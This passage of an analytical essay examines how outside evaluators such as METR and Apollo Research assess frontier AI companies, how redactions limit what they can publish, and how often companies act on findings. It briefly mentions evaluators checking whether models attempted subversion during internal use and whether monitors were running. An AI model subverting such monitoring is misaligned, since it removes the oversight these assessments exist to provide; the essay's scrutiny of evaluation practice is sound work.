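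This protects OpenAI from a report based on gossip or a misunderstanding, and OpenAI has some reason not to refuse, because readers will learn of a refusal. How much they learn depends on whether Apollo can say what OpenAI declined to attest to. Readers would see "OpenAI declined to attest to whether a monitor was running" as a serious warning, but they could conclude little from "OpenAI declined one attestation".

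The ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable is probably weaker than it sounds, because almost everything an embedded assessor sees is confidential and OpenAI could nearly always give another reason for a redaction. Apollo's right to describe the effect of a redaction is a better safeguard, since it doesn't require anyone to prove a motive.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in its September letter. The signatories want companies to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements and allow the release of findings and evidence. Companies could redact material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process.

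| Terms | What the company can hold back | What the assessor can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI contract excerpts, stricter version (2025) | Any publication, by not approving it | Nothing stated |
| METR's four-company pilot (2026) | Non-public evidence | Whether missing information was important to the conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic (2026) | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
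| Apollo Research at OpenAI (2026) | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter (proposal, 2026) | Information whose release would harm one of the listed interests | Its methods, its findings, its access and the broader terms |

Even the AI Evaluator Forum's proposal would have allowed many of the redactions that companies want, because "intellectual property" can cover most facts about how a company trains its models.

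To make assessments easier to publish, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report the outcome publicly. One such claim at OpenAI is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. An evaluator can publish a verdict on that claim even if the logs behind it must stay secret, and readers will know exactly what the verdict refers to.

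An evaluator also needs to be willing to withdraw if redactions would make its report misleading. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the organisation to refusing work that would misrepresent its results. That would give Apollo a reason to reject terms that let a company publish only the reassuring findings of an assessment.

### METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

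The most important test of the newer terms so far is METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. If AI greatly speeds up the development of its successors, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than companies or governments can prepare for them.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also examined performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys.

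*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had better access than it expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

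The published evidence relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

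METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the effects are additive, a pace of 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, of which AI contributed 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. If the true pace were 1.4, AI's contribution would be 0.32, and at 1.1 it would be 0.08. A reader therefore needs to know how reliable the 80% is and which pace to believe.

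Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

The redactions probably affected the more worrying half of the assessment most. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Mowshowitz infers that the benchmark argument is only the part METR could publish, and that METR has a stronger case. He may be right, but much of the redacted evidence is ambiguous, so it may not all support the same conclusion.

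### What a reader can still check

Readers can check the benchmark analysis fairly well. They can see how the estimate changes with METR's assumptions and calculate their own trend from publicly available models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would fit a different explanation, in which Anthropic's capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. The scores of the unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, but outsiders can't run those models, so they have to trust Anthropic's scores for the data points that matter most.

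Readers can't check METR's 80% estimate, because METR based it partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. They also have little way to check METR's confident conclusion that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, because Anthropic treats information about training compute as commercially sensitive.

The information that remains public varies in quality. For example, Anthropic's staff, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR regarded this as very loose evidence. Overall research may also speed up by less than that, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

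METR's access produced one finding that no outsider could have made. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which was considered more likely too high than too low, although it was plausible that Anthropic exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

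Anthropic's public wording was accurate but misleading about how close the estimate was to two. An ordinary reader would probably have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was some distance below it. Only someone who has read both versions can correct that impression, and Anthropic let METR do so.

METR could also judge whether redactions are justified, since it sees both the redacted and unredacted versions. METR (2025) did so for Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage and found the redactions justified on balance. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on Anthropic's February 2026 report, says that METR did not review whether leaving out the non-public evidence was appropriate. In November, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". It would help if METR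 always gave an opinion on the redactions.

### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Details of how a leading company uses AI in its research would be valuable to its rivals and could speed up AI development everywhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down, so the company can defend the secrecy on safety grounds. The redactions also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

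Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. She described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

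Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title and date, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the information, but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it privately to a committee that scrutinises AI. Byrne is right to distinguish publishing the information from sharing it privately. A confidential copy could still leak, but Anthropic has already shown the evidence to METR's staff, so it evidently trusts some outsiders with it.

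A second qualified reader might be better than a parliamentary committee, whose members would probably struggle to interpret training metrics. The UK AI Security Institute, which has relevant expertise and already works with Anthropic, could read the unredacted assessment and publicly state whether it agrees with METR, without revealing anything else. Readers would still have to trust somebody's judgement, but they would be misled only if two organisations with different funders made the same mistake.

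That wouldn't satisfy Cotra, who argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. A standard for research acceleration, for example, would need to specify which measurements count and how to interpret them. Other researchers can't criticise or improve measurements they have never seen. Redaction can therefore slow the development of better tests, even when the conclusion it obscures is correct.

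### How often companies visibly respond

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, is the broadest study of what happens after outsiders publish a finding. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at the centre collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026 and contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

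The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. They then looked for a public response from the developer. A response counted only if it was a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The developer also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding.

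Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no such response. The researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% of findings counted as having no response would include any problem that a company fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. The researchers therefore conclude that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses, not that companies ignore most findings.

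The sample also contains only published findings. It excludes problems that assessors reported privately and companies fixed before release, which would make companies look less responsive than they are. It also excludes findings that a contract kept secret, which companies may have been less likely to act on. The study covers frontier developers in general, so the 86% may not describe the Forum's six members. Casper also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter two months before publication, so he had already publicly called for companies to accept more outside scrutiny.

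The result is not reassuring, even with these limits. Crediting an evaluator takes a company very little effort, and a company that had fixed a publicised hazard would usually have a reason to announce it. Even if the true response rate is much higher than 14%, customers and regulators often can't tell which problems remain.

### Findings that changed something

Outside findings have changed what companies write. METR's May 2026 review recommended that Anthropic improve its staff surveys with a larger sample, more detailed answer options and different framing, and that it report evidence giving earlier warning of AI progress. When METR updated its review to reflect the changes Anthropic planned, it still referred readers to the original, which covered the report as METR had first received it. This is sensible because a reader who saw only the corrected report and a milder review wouldn't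 know how weak the evidence had been when Anthropic relied on it.

Findings also led OpenAI to revise its gpt-oss experiment and to work on weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Each of these changes let the company proceed with its plans. A launch delayed or cancelled because of an outside finding would be much better evidence that assessors influence decisions. Anthropic has recently paused the release of its next frontier model, according to a British MP's question to the government, recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The question appeared less than a month after METR's assessment, so METR's work may have contributed, but neither the question nor the government's answer links the pause to an outside finding.

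Anthropic's response to METR's doubts about its early warning threshold is also unclear. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view, based on METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Writing to the committee, White says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions about acceleration, and mentions voluntary steps towards Amodei's principles for AI safety legislation. White doesn't mention the threshold, although it connects METR's finding to Anthropic's own rules.

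### Making a response routine

Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They recommend formal mechanisms for responding to findings, fixing the problems, verifying the fixes and following up. Apollo similarly worries that embedded evaluators may accomplish little if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development.

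Forum members could adopt some of this without a law. OpenAI's public record of how it handled the gpt-oss reviewers' recommendations is a good example. A company could promise to publish a similar record for every significant finding within 30 days and to ask the original assessor to retest any fix. If it couldn't safely describe a weakness in public, it could give the details to its board and publish only the number of unresolved findings.

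The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories also want evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered communication with company boards. This would matter most before a launch, when the managers who receive a report may also be responsible for meeting the release date. With that access, Heron's virologists could have taken their 55% result to directors with the authority to delay the launch. The directors might still have agreed with the manager, but they would have known that the virologists objected.
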